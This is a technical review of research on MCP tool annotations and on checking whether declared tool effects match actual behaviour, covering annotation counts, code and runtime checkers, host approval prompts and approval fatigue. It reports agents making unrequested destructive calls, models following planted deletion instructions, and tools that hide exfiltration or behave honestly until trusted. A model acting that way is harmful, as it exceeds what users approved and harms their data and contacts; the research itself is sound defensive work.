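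The second proposal, SEP-1913, would label data as well as tools. GitHub and OpenAI developed it after running MCP in production. As Morrow summarised it in January 2026, a tool's result could be marked as sensitive or private, as coming from the open world and as showing signs of malicious activity, and its source could be recorded. A search with mixed results could mark each item separately. The marks would persist as the agent worked, and the host could attach them to later requests. A host that had received private data could then refuse to pass it to an open-world tool. Experimental code for the proposal by the GitHub user kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also lets servers declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go and how severe its outcome could be.

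SEP-1913 comes closer to N3 than anything in the current protocol, but it would not have caught the breach by `archive_project`. The server transfers the files from the project folder to the archive internally, and the host receives only the message "Archived 214 files", so it would have no private content to track. A declared destination might help if it named the archive and the host could look up who reads it.

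Neither proposal is part of MCP. SEP-1862 became a draft on 4 February 2026, according to an automated message on the proposal, and MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, lists both as drafts. MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is undergoing informal review. Neither proposal is on the MCP project's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries from as late as 5 October 2026.

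The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints in the protocol's latest revision, of 28 July 2026, though that revision removed sessions, introduced new rules for caching lists of tools and loosened restrictions on schemas. The hints may stay as they are for some time. The roadmap that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published in August sets priorities for the next six to twelve months, and tool hints are not among them. The annotations it mentions are labels that give a piece of content's intended audience and priority. Proposals outside the priority areas can still succeed, but they face a longer wait and need a stronger justification. The charter's interest group, led by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, can only recommend changes.

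### How many tools carry annotations

Three counts from 2026 give very different pictures of how often developers fill in the fields.

Trofimov and Novikov's 98,291 tools came from MCP's official registry. They contacted the 9,234 of its 18,688 distinct servers that offered a remote address and asked each for its list of tools, without calling any of them. Just over half, 4,838 servers, returned at least one tool. One publisher, Pipeworx, ran 1,274 of these servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools. Every Pipeworx tool sets all four hints, which lowers the overall share of tools with no annotation to 26.0%. Without Pipeworx's tools, that share rises to 47.2%.

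*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers servers that run on the user's own machine and are published on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. In August, Afsar drew 400 of 7,258 such servers at random and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest use of annotations. The researchers ranked GitHub projects by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. Of the 1,856 tools on these servers, 325 used annotations.

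| Count | Servers | Tools | No annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | remote, in the official registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | remote, in the official registry | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | random draw of local npm packages | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting individual tools when developers decide whether to annotate a whole server at once. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. The largest server had 300 tools, so its developer's choice alone could move the overall figure by almost 11 percentage points. Pipeworx had the same effect on a larger scale.

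The samples may also differ in age. Afsar found that the number of remote-only servers in the registry grew by 70.1% in 39 days, against 26.3% for those available only as local packages. Remote servers are therefore newer on average, so more of their developers would have started after the hints existed. Age might also explain the result for popular GitHub projects, since stars accumulate over time. Shi and colleagues probably collected their data earlier as well, because they searched for reported vulnerabilities in February 2026. Developers looking for an example to copy at that time would have found little, since MCP's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May, when the project merged olaservo's (2026) *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

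Popularity alone is a poor explanation for how often tools lack annotations. Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of reference servers and popular community servers. In that set, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, compared with 58.8% in the random draw. However, the set included only 16 working servers, and Afsar attributes its lower rate to the reference servers.

All three counts weight every tool equally, however often agents call it, so none of these figures gives the chance that an agent's next call will go to an annotated tool. The 47.2% and 58.8% figures are the most informative for the registry as a whole, because they cover its remote and local parts without letting one publisher dominate. Even these leave out servers that failed to respond or start.

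### Why so few tools have a meaningful destructiveHint

In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, but only 12.9% set it where it applies. The other 52.8% also declare themselves read-only, which makes the value of `destructiveHint` meaningless. Most of the 34.2% that leave the field out have no annotations of any kind.

The applicable 12.9% consists of 3.1% of tools declared as possibly destructive and, by subtraction, 9.8% that may write but are declared to make only additive changes. Only the second group uses `destructiveHint` to declare a non-effect. Excluding Pipeworx's tools changes the figures only slightly, to 11.7% applicable and 3.2% declared as possibly destructive.

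The figure is low mostly because so many tools are marked read-only, so it doesn't show that developers are hiding destructive tools. It does show that the field gives a host little information about the tools for which it most needs it. A filled-in field may not reflect a decision either. Trofimov and Novikov don't infer a tool author's intent from a value, because a template can set all four hints for every tool at once. None of the three counts tested whether the values are true.

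Developers rarely put the missing information in the description instead. Shi and colleagues classified the descriptions of their 1,856 tools and found that 65.2% stated only the tool's basic function, while 7.0% included a security restriction, guidance against misuse or a limit on access.

### Review by a platform

A platform that distributes tools can require more than the protocol does. OpenAI's plugin review requires developers to set explicit values for the hints and justify them in writing. Explicit values remove the ambiguity of a blank field, and the written justification makes it harder to present values copied from a template as a deliberate choice.

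A written reason can also expose a mistake that a true-or-false value would hide. To justify setting `openWorldHint` to `false` for the original `archive_project`, its developer might write that the tool works only on the company's shared drive. A reviewer could test that claim by archiving a project with an outside address on its member list and checking whether that address receives an email. Writing the reason might itself remind the developer about the notice. If the claim were false, the platform would have a record of who made it and why.

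However, the review is limited to what the hints can describe. A developer can justify all four values for `archive_project` without considering who will be able to read the archived files, because none of the hints covers read access. The reviewer also approves only the version they saw, and a developer who runs the plugin on their own server can change its code afterwards.

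## Checking a declaration against what the tool does

A tester can check a declaration by running the tool. The tester saves the state of the system the tool acts on before and after a call, then compares the two. If they differ in a way the declaration rules out, the declaration is wrong. If a tool has no declaration, the tester can write one from the differences observed over many calls.

### Inferring effects by comparing states

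*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies this method to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of how well models use tools. The leaderboard's multi-turn tasks run on eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a travel agency. The services have 128 functions in total, and the documentation doesn't list side effects for any of them. Because the services are simulated, a tester can put one into a known state, copy all its variables, make one call and copy the variables again.

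The researchers replayed 5,188 recorded conversations in this way and added 2,041 successful calls of their own from many different starting states. They classified a function as a write if at least one successful call altered the state, and as a read otherwise. They considered a write idempotent if immediately repeating a call never had any further effect, and they defined its footprint as everything its calls had altered.

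The result was 79 reads and 49 writes, 16 of which were not idempotent. Some labels would be hard to guess from the documentation. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying a file is not. The command `cd`, which changes the current folder, is idempotent when it enters a named folder but not when it moves up a level.

`cd` also shows that a test's result depends on what the tester saves. The file system keeps its current folder in a private variable. The leaderboard's checker ignores private variables, so a checker of that kind would detect no change from `cd`. Kovalenko and Redchych saved private variables too, leaving out only four items, including a clock reading and the random-number generators.

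A single observed change proves that a function writes, but "read" means only that nobody has seen the function change anything. For example, the researchers classed a weather function that returns an error by design as a read after 82 failed calls. The comparison also misses effects outside the simulation. `contact_customer_support` changes no variable, but a real version would reach a person, so it would be wrong to derive N2, the declaration that a tool contacts nobody, from the comparison.

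The same comparison can reveal effects that a tool reports but does not produce. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the state-changing tools of four agent benchmarks against their interfaces and confirmed seven defects. One type they looked for was the phantom effect, where a tool reports success without making the change.

Outside a simulator, a control run helps separate the tool's effects from unrelated changes. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a test for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The test runs the same task with and without the skill from matching initial states, and reports a violation only if the skill caused an effect that exceeds the skill's advertised behavior.

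### Which changes are destructive

Comparing states shows that something changed, but not how much the change matters. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it cannot be undone or affects a third party, which covers payments, messages and physical actions as well as lost data. Both authors and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, applied this definition without seeing each other's labels.

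Their agreement on the 49 writes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. All four gave the same label to 38 writes. On three others, both humans disagreed with both models:

| Function | Question | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo` | Does overwriting a file's content count as deletion? | no | yes |
| `rmdir` | Does removing an empty folder count as deletion? | yes | no |
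| `create_ticket` | Does filing a ticket reach the support staff? | no | yes |

The second author alone marked six more functions as destructive. These included pressing a car's brake pedal, unfollowing a user (which changes that user's list of followers), and `mv`, which moves a file and is the closest of the 128 functions to `archive_project`. So a developer setting `destructiveHint` for a tool that moves files has to decide a question on which careful annotators split three to one.

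The researchers resolved these cases by counting a function as destructive if any annotator did, which made 24 functions destructive. A majority vote would have let the two models' shared opinion decide every tie, since they come from the same company and agreed on 48 of the 49 writes. The choice of labels greatly affects safety statistics. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 unrequested destructive calls by the final labels, but 70 by the first author's own labels. N1 avoids the problem by naming the files that may change, so a tester can check it without deciding whether a change is serious.

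### Inferring contracts from documents and traces

For a real service, a developer may have only the documentation and some logs. Babu and Iyer measured how accurately language models infer contracts from such evidence, using 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew.

The precondition and effect scores below are F1 scores, which reach 1 only when a list has no missing or extra entries. The last two columns give the share of tools with the right risk label and the share whose whole contract was right. All figures are averages over several models.

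| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Risk label | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| The above and input/output schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Giving the models more text improved the preconditions they inferred but made the effects worse. In Babu and Iyer's example of a calendar search, several models inferred that the tool produces a list of events, as a person would describe it, but the correct contract lists the event identifier that the next tool needs. Execution traces, which record the state before and after a call, show the identifier appearing. With both documentation and traces, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.98 on effects and got 77% of contracts exactly right. Some of the remaining errors were harmless,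 such as an extra field.

The risk label is the closest thing to a warning about destructive effects in these contracts, and without traces it was wrong for about a third of the tools. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share anything.

The high score for effects is also little evidence that the method can identify unwanted ones. The traces came mainly from successful runs of simulated tools, which did what they were meant to do. A method that learns from such traces will miss rare effects, and Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real logs may also lack rare but important behaviour.

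### Comparing descriptions with code

A checker can also read the code without running it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python this way. (They are a different team from the Shi, Fu and colleagues who counted annotations on popular GitHub projects.) They treat a description as a list of permitted effects, so any effect in the code that the description omits counts as a mismatch.

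For each tool, the detector DCIChecker collects the function that handles the call and the project's own helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep, then lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model compares this code with the tool's description twice, once when asked whether the two are consistent and once when asked whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question biases the answer. On a sample of 400 real tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches with the first question alone. With the second, it found all of them, but 21% of its reports were false alarms. When the two answers differ, the model is given a third prompt to weigh the arguments for each.

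Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description to check. DCIChecker reported mismatches in 1,907 of the other 17,030 (11.2%), and 35% of all servers had at least one mismatch. Most were errors about what the tool does. The most common kind, 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that overstated what the code does.

Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 473 tools (2.8% of those checked). This category covers lasting changes to the system, data sent elsewhere and heavy use of resources. The true number is probably higher, because each tool was counted under one main type even if it had several problems. For example, one tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text but uploaded the file to an outside company, which is both a false claim about what the tool does and an undisclosed transfer of data. Another, described as simply echoing a message,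 added a secret key to its reply.

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker's findings were right 96% of the time and that it caught 97% of the mismatches in a sample of 400 tools. The 97% figure is too high for the whole collection, because half of the sample were tools DCIChecker had already flagged. Among the 200 it had passed, human reviewers found five mismatches, or 2.5%. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed overall and caught about 83% of all mismatches. Five cases are a small basis for an estimate, but the reported mismatch rate of 11.2% is more likely too low than too high.

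A detector of this kind would have a good chance of catching the courtesy notice in the original `archive_project`, because the code contains a call that sends email. The breach of N1 is harder to see, because code that follows a shortcut can look like any other code that moves files. Whether the code touches another project's templates depends on what is in the folder. Whether the tool breaches N3 depends on who can read the archive, and the code may not show that.

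### Checking the effects found by program analysis

DCIChecker relies on a language model's judgment. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, replace that judgment with a deterministic program. Working at Brown University, they built a prototype for tools written in the programming language Rust. It follows data through the code and finds every known operation on files or the network that a call could reach. From these it writes a synopsis, such as the following for a tool that saves text to a file:

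```text
input(path) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line shows that something derived from the text is sent over the network. The researchers had added code that reported usage statistics and had not mentioned it in the tool's description. A host that receives the synopsis can refuse the call when the user is working on confidential code.

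The synopsis cannot show which files the tool will write to, since the path is known only when the tool is called. For `archive_project`, it would expose a false N2 but leave N1 undecided. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path with the user's policy at run time. A second analysis checks that the developer has wrapped every operation and that no code could alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox.

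They tested this in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions, but also one harmless version, because it could not rule out a write to the wrong folder. With the sandboxes, the prototype handled all six correctly. The test was small, and the researchers supplied the policies themselves.

The method also has gaps that matter for real tools. The analysis stops where the tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. Many tools are written in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably than Rust. A synopsis is useful only if the server runs the analysed code, so the design calls for remote attestation, in which special hardware in the server certifies which program is running.

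### What 300 clean runs can show

One call that moves another project's templates refutes N1, but clean calls can't prove it, however many there are, because N1 covers every call anyone could make. Clean calls can still be used to estimate an upper limit on how often breaches happen.

Suppose a tester runs `archive_project` on 300 projects chosen at random and finds no breach. Let $p$ be the share of all projects for which the tool would breach N1. The chance that 300 independent runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

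$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the tool breaches N1 for fewer than about 1% of projects. The rule of three is a general shortcut for this upper limit, which is about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A limit of 1% is weak for a harmful effect. A company that archives 2,000 projects a year could have up to 20 breaches. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs.

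Each run also has to be able to reveal a breach. For N1, the tester can use a separate copy of the shared drive so that colleagues' edits don't interfere. A program records the location and contents of every file on the copy before and after the call. The record has to cover the whole drive because any change outside the project or the archive breaches N1. If the tool schedules work for later, the tester has to wait and compare again.

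The choice of projects matters as much as their number. If 2% of projects contain a shortcut to shared templates, the chance that 300 random projects include none is about 0.2%. If only one project in 1,000 has one, the chance is 74%, and the tool will probably pass. If the tester invents 300 folders and fills them with ordinary documents, the tool will pass every time, and the rule of three will not give a limit on its failure rate in real projects.

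A tester who thinks of shortcuts can put one in a test folder and find the breach with a single call. This takes far less effort to find a breach, but it doesn't estimate how often breaches occur. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes an automated version for skills. Many harmful branches of a skill run only when certain files, credentials or saved state are present, so the system creates these before each test. It also replaces some outside applications with fakes that record what the skill tries to do. A fake mail server would catch the courtesy notice, refuting N2, without sending anything to the client.

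### When the tested tool is not the tool in use

The rule of three assumes that later calls resemble the tests. A tool that can detect a test breaks this assumption, even if its developer meant no harm. Many programs turn off outgoing email when a setting marks the environment as a test. If `archive_project` had such a setting, it would pass any number of tests for N2 and then send its notice on the first real call. Test runs can also share a hidden condition. If a tool deletes old files only on the last day of the month, 300 runs on the 12th reveal no more about that behaviour than one run.

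For these reasons, some security researchers do not treat a clean run as evidence of safety. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) records a test as inconclusive if the agent refuses to use the skill, the run times out or execution never reaches the suspicious code. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) warns that one sandbox run does not cover all of a skill's behaviour. A large random sample of realistic calls supports an upper limit on the rate of accidental breaches, but not on the rate of breaches that a developer is trying to hide.

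A tool may also change after someone has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper each day. After users approve it, its developer adds code that searches their documents for financial terms and uploads the matches. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the host does not ask for approval again. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of servers that behave honestly until they have gained trust, and reports that all six frontier agents it tested were substantially susceptible.

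Changes are common even without an attack. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in MCP's public registry. In 40.6% of them, a description or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the user's host has a way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show changes in what the tools do. Once the code behind `archive_project` has changed, the 300 clean runs are evidence only about the old code.

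### Code review, signed versions and repeated scans

Code review can reveal behavior that tests do not trigger. A reviewer who reads the line that turns off email in test mode will know that N2 is false. But reviewers need the source, and Kraishan could obtain it for only two-thirds of the servers in the registry. The published source may also differ from the running code when a tool runs on the developer's own machine.

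To address that difference, a reviewer can sign a digest of the version they checked, and a host can refuse to run any other version. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a program's files, and it changes when the files change. The signature has to cover the code, because signing only the tool's definition would not expose a new release that has the same description but behaves differently. A user of a tool on a remote server has no files to fingerprint and would need something like the attestation that Adam and colleagues propose.

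A fixed version number gives less protection than a digest of everything the tool runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven gave different responses although their versions were pinned. Three were weather tools with new content. Another three changed after reinstallation because their specifications allowed a range of versions for a library they depend on. None of the changes was evidence of malice, but they show that the code and data behind a pinned tool can change.

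Repeated scans limit how long a change goes unnoticed. Chen and colleagues record a tool's responses when a company approves it and later compare new responses with the record. They draw the test requests at random from a larger secret set, since an attacker who knew the requests could answer those correctly and misbehave on the rest. In a trial with an agent and tampered tools, the check reduced the tasks that received wrong values from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes the test requests did not trigger.

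Comparing responses would not reveal a breach of N1, because `archive_project` returns "Archived 214 files" whether or not it has moved someone else's templates. The company would have to repeat the whole-drive comparison for every new version and include the shortcut folder in the tests. It could also run the comparison after real calls, in time to repair a breach of N1, but a mail log would reveal a breach of N2 only after the notice had gone out.

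## Whether models and host programs act on declarations

Even an accurate declaration prevents side effects only if the model or host program acts on it. The model could ask its user before calling a tool declared destructive, or the host could hold the call until a person approves it. Researchers tested both in 2026 and found that in most cases the declaration made no difference.

### What models do when they see a declaration

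Kovalenko and Redchych, who derived the effect labels in CAREFUL-BENCH by comparing states, also used the benchmark to test directly whether models act on declarations. They added each function's labels to its description, using MCP's read-only, destructive and idempotent hints, and changed nothing else. Eight models worked through the same 800 conversations with and without the hints. Seven were open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the eighth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

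The hints had no measurable effect. Task success changed by less than one percentage point for seven models and by 1.9 points for the eighth, a difference that chance could explain. Destructive calls that the task did not require, the main thing the hints should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for five. For example, Haiku's total fell from 201 to 193, while the total for the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 256 to 301.

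The result applies only to models that were not told what to do with the hints. A host's developer could add a line such as "ask before calling any tool marked destructive", but Kovalenko and Redchych did not test whether that would help. Their test also gave models little reason to be cautious. The user was a script that never answered questions, so a model that stopped to ask for permission failed that part of the task.

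Incomplete labels also weakened the hints. The hints came from an earlier round of labelling that marked 17 functions as destructive, but the scores use the final list of 24. Of the 201 unrequested calls that Haiku made without hints, 82 went to the seven functions added later. So for about two-fifths of the calls that the hints were meant to prevent, they did not mark the function as destructive.

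Many unrequested calls also happened because a function was missing, which no hint would fix. The benchmark withholds a function that the task needs in a quarter of the conversations, and the models often used a destructive one instead. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which had the highest success rate, made 104 unrequested destructive calls in those 200 conversations, compared with 48 in the 200 basic ones.

In separate runs without hints, Kovalenko and Redchych replaced the silent user with one who answered, and who said yes when a model proposed a destructive action that the task required. Of the 800 conversations, 712 required at least one such action. Haiku completed six of these with every destructive call confirmed and none unrequested, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other six models completed none. Having a user who answered raised Haiku's overall success by 4.4 points, but Haiku mostly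 asked for clarification, and only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls followed a yes.

These counts show that the models rarely ask for permission unprompted, so a host program that requires a person to confirm an action cannot rely on the model to ask. They do not show that the models were reckless, because the users in this benchmark state what they want in full, and someone who has just said "delete the draft" hardly needs to be asked whether to delete it.

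### Training models on declared effects

Training might succeed where hints alone did not. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, their simulated office, for this purpose and published it in October 2026. Each tool declares one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule of conduct:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | do not call it for a value you already know |
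| Read | looks at data without changing it | list emails | do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move a calendar event | read the current data first |
| Destructive | deletes data, reaches people or moves money | send an email | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The researchers used the declarations to generate example tasks and check the solutions automatically. They trained adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, for Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of office task. On a held-out set with new kinds of task and irrelevant tools added to the list, it rose from 52% to 81%. The first adapter made no unconfirmed destructive calls in the 498 familiar tasks, while the model without an adapter made 94.

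The adapters that produced these gains never received the declarations as input, so the gains show only that declarations help developers produce training data, not that a model will act on a declaration in its input.

Little of the confirmation behavior carried over to a second test domain, an online shop, whose 17 tools did not appear in training but whose written rules were the same. An adapter trained on a cleaned version of the data raised success from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the increase in unconfirmed actions to the model having learned to confirm before calling tools with particular names, rather than before causing a particular kind of effect.

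They tried to correct this by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, still well above the untrained model's 7. The success rate on purchase tasks rose from 32% to 50%. A different change, meant to teach the model to decline when no available tool fits the request, raised unconfirmed calls to 64.

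Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after adapter training, with counts rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39. This is weaker evidence, because the untrained versions completed at most 14% of the shop tasks and so had few occasions to pay for anything. None of the models has more than 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn the rule instead of the names. A host whose code checks for a destructive label does not need to generalise in this way, because it treats a shop's tools just like a calendar's.

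### Which hosts ask before a destructive call

Few hosts contain such code. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the two ways to involve a person before an MCP tool runs. The host can hold the call until the user approves it, or the server can ask the user through elicitation, an MCP feature in which the host displays a question from the server. Elicitation works only if the host supports it.

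For the servers, the researchers sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. They read the code without running it. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, including those that send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models classified a sample of 366 tools and judged 269 destructive. Two human annotators agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools. The flagging program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to correct their estimates.

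An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). This includes 20% whose only safeguard is a destructive annotation. Most of the remaining tools require an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set itself. Fewer than 1% prompt a person to confirm, and some of those run anyway when the host cannot display the prompt.

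The 41 hosts were popular open-source projects, 25 of them applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. In a default setup, 16 of the applications and all the toolkits have no approval step. Seven hosts ask before ordinary tool calls, and one, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to a language model. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses annotations as its main rule for when to ask. For the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, setting `destructiveHint` to true changes nothing, because they either ask anyway or never ask.

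Codex CLI uses annotations to remove prompts, which is riskier than using them to add prompts. It asks before running a tool unless the server declares the tool non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. The code editor VS Code, one of the seven hosts that ask, also skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. With accurate annotations, the original `archive_project` would trigger a prompt in Codex CLI. But if its developer reasoned that moving files loses nothing, forgot about the courtesy notice, and so declared the tool non-destructive and closed-world, Codex CLI would run it without asking.

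Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen by default. In 60.7% of the pairs where the host is an application, the call needs no human approval. In live tests with several agent toolkits, low-cost models often followed instructions to delete things that appeared in text an outsider could have planted. The 60.7% depends heavily on the choice of hosts, because each host counts equally however many people use it. Adding seven closed-source applications, whose behaviour the researchers took from documentation, lowers the figure to 47.5%.

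They also calculated what would happen if one side changed its defaults. These figures are for the 25 open-source applications, and the last column covers tools that the program flagged but the reviewers judged harmless:

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
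| Every host displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is declared safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Displaying servers' questions helps little because few servers send any. Requiring an answer before every destructive tool call would break most combinations of host and server, since most hosts cannot relay the question. A server also cannot detect whether the host has already obtained approval, so it would sometimes refuse calls that the user had just allowed. Yao and colleagues suggest a way for hosts to declare that they obtain human approval, which would let servers refuse only when nobody had been asked.

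Prompting for every tool not declared read-only or non-destructive is by far the most effective change. This applies MCP's defaults strictly, so it works even for servers whose developers added no annotations. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that their servers declare safe. Counting the tools that the flagging program missed, the figure would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The drawback is a large increase in prompts for harmless tools.

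### When an approved call has a different effect

An approval can also go out of date before the call runs. Suppose a host shows the user that `archive_project` will notify the project's five members, and the user approves. A colleague then adds the outside client to the member list. The tool and its arguments have not changed, but the client will now get the notice too.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this problem stale consent. It can arise whenever a call refers to something indirectly. A group address may have gained members, a search may match more rows than before, or a pointer such as "latest version" may now refer to a different version. The server may also fill in a default value that the user never saw.

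The paper's remedy is EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. For a risky call, it first does a dry run, which works out the effects without causing them. The user approves these specific effects, such as messages to five named people. Immediately before the real call, EffectGuard works out the effects again and lets the call through only if the approval still covers them:

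$$\mathit{effects}_{\text{now}} \subseteq \mathit{effects}_{\text{approved}}$$

The client's address is not among the approved effects, so the call stops. If a member had left the list instead, the call could go ahead, because it would have fewer effects. The condition has the same form as a permitted list, except that it covers one call and the user has approved its contents.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool calls proposed by language models in four controlled domains. When users' approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals led to an unsafe effect broader than the one approved. EffectGuard prevented all of these effects and blocked no harmless calls. Locking each approval to a snapshot of the system's state also prevented them all, but it blocked some harmless calls. A simpler method, in which users approve the arguments after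 the system has resolved them, applied to only 49.0% of cases and still failed when a pointer moved or a default value changed. Because the domains were controlled, the 7.8% does not estimate how often approvals become outdated in an ordinary office.

A dry run is useful only if it predicts the real call. If the preview for `archive_project` lists the files but omits the notice, the user will approve an incomplete list. The second check will compare two previews with the same omission and detect no difference. So the preview is also a declaration, and a host has to trust whoever wrote the code that produces it.

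*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design for coding agents that depends less on prediction. The system executes the command and reports its effects to an approver, which in this design is another language model. It keeps the resulting state only if the approver allows it, so the approver reviews the actual run. This works better for changes to files than for messages. The approver is also instructed not to treat the absence of an observed network effect as proof of safety.

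Besides people's approvals, an agent may act on other evidence that can expire, such as a snapshot of a web page or a result from another agent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the evidence justifying an action must still be valid, and must still refer to the same effect, when the effect becomes permanent.

### Approval fatigue

All these designs, except those with a model as approver, assume that a person reads the prompt. That assumption may fail because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they are willing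 to say no when the question seems worth considering.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, because it was announcing a switch from manual approval to an automated check. The low rate may also be partly due to the test environment, where testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The test environment less easily explains the decline within sessions, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

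Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% do so. Of the developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained both the awareness and the habit. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

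Inattention greatly reduces the benefit of prompting people more often. Under current defaults, a person is asked to approve the call in about 35 of every 100 pairings of an application with a destructive tool. That would rise to about 94 if every host prompted unless a tool was declared safe. But if people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous calls, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop the call in about 13 of the 100 pairings, up from 5 under current defaults. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies a result about coding commands to every kind of tool. The extra prompts for harmless tools could also lower the rejection rate further.

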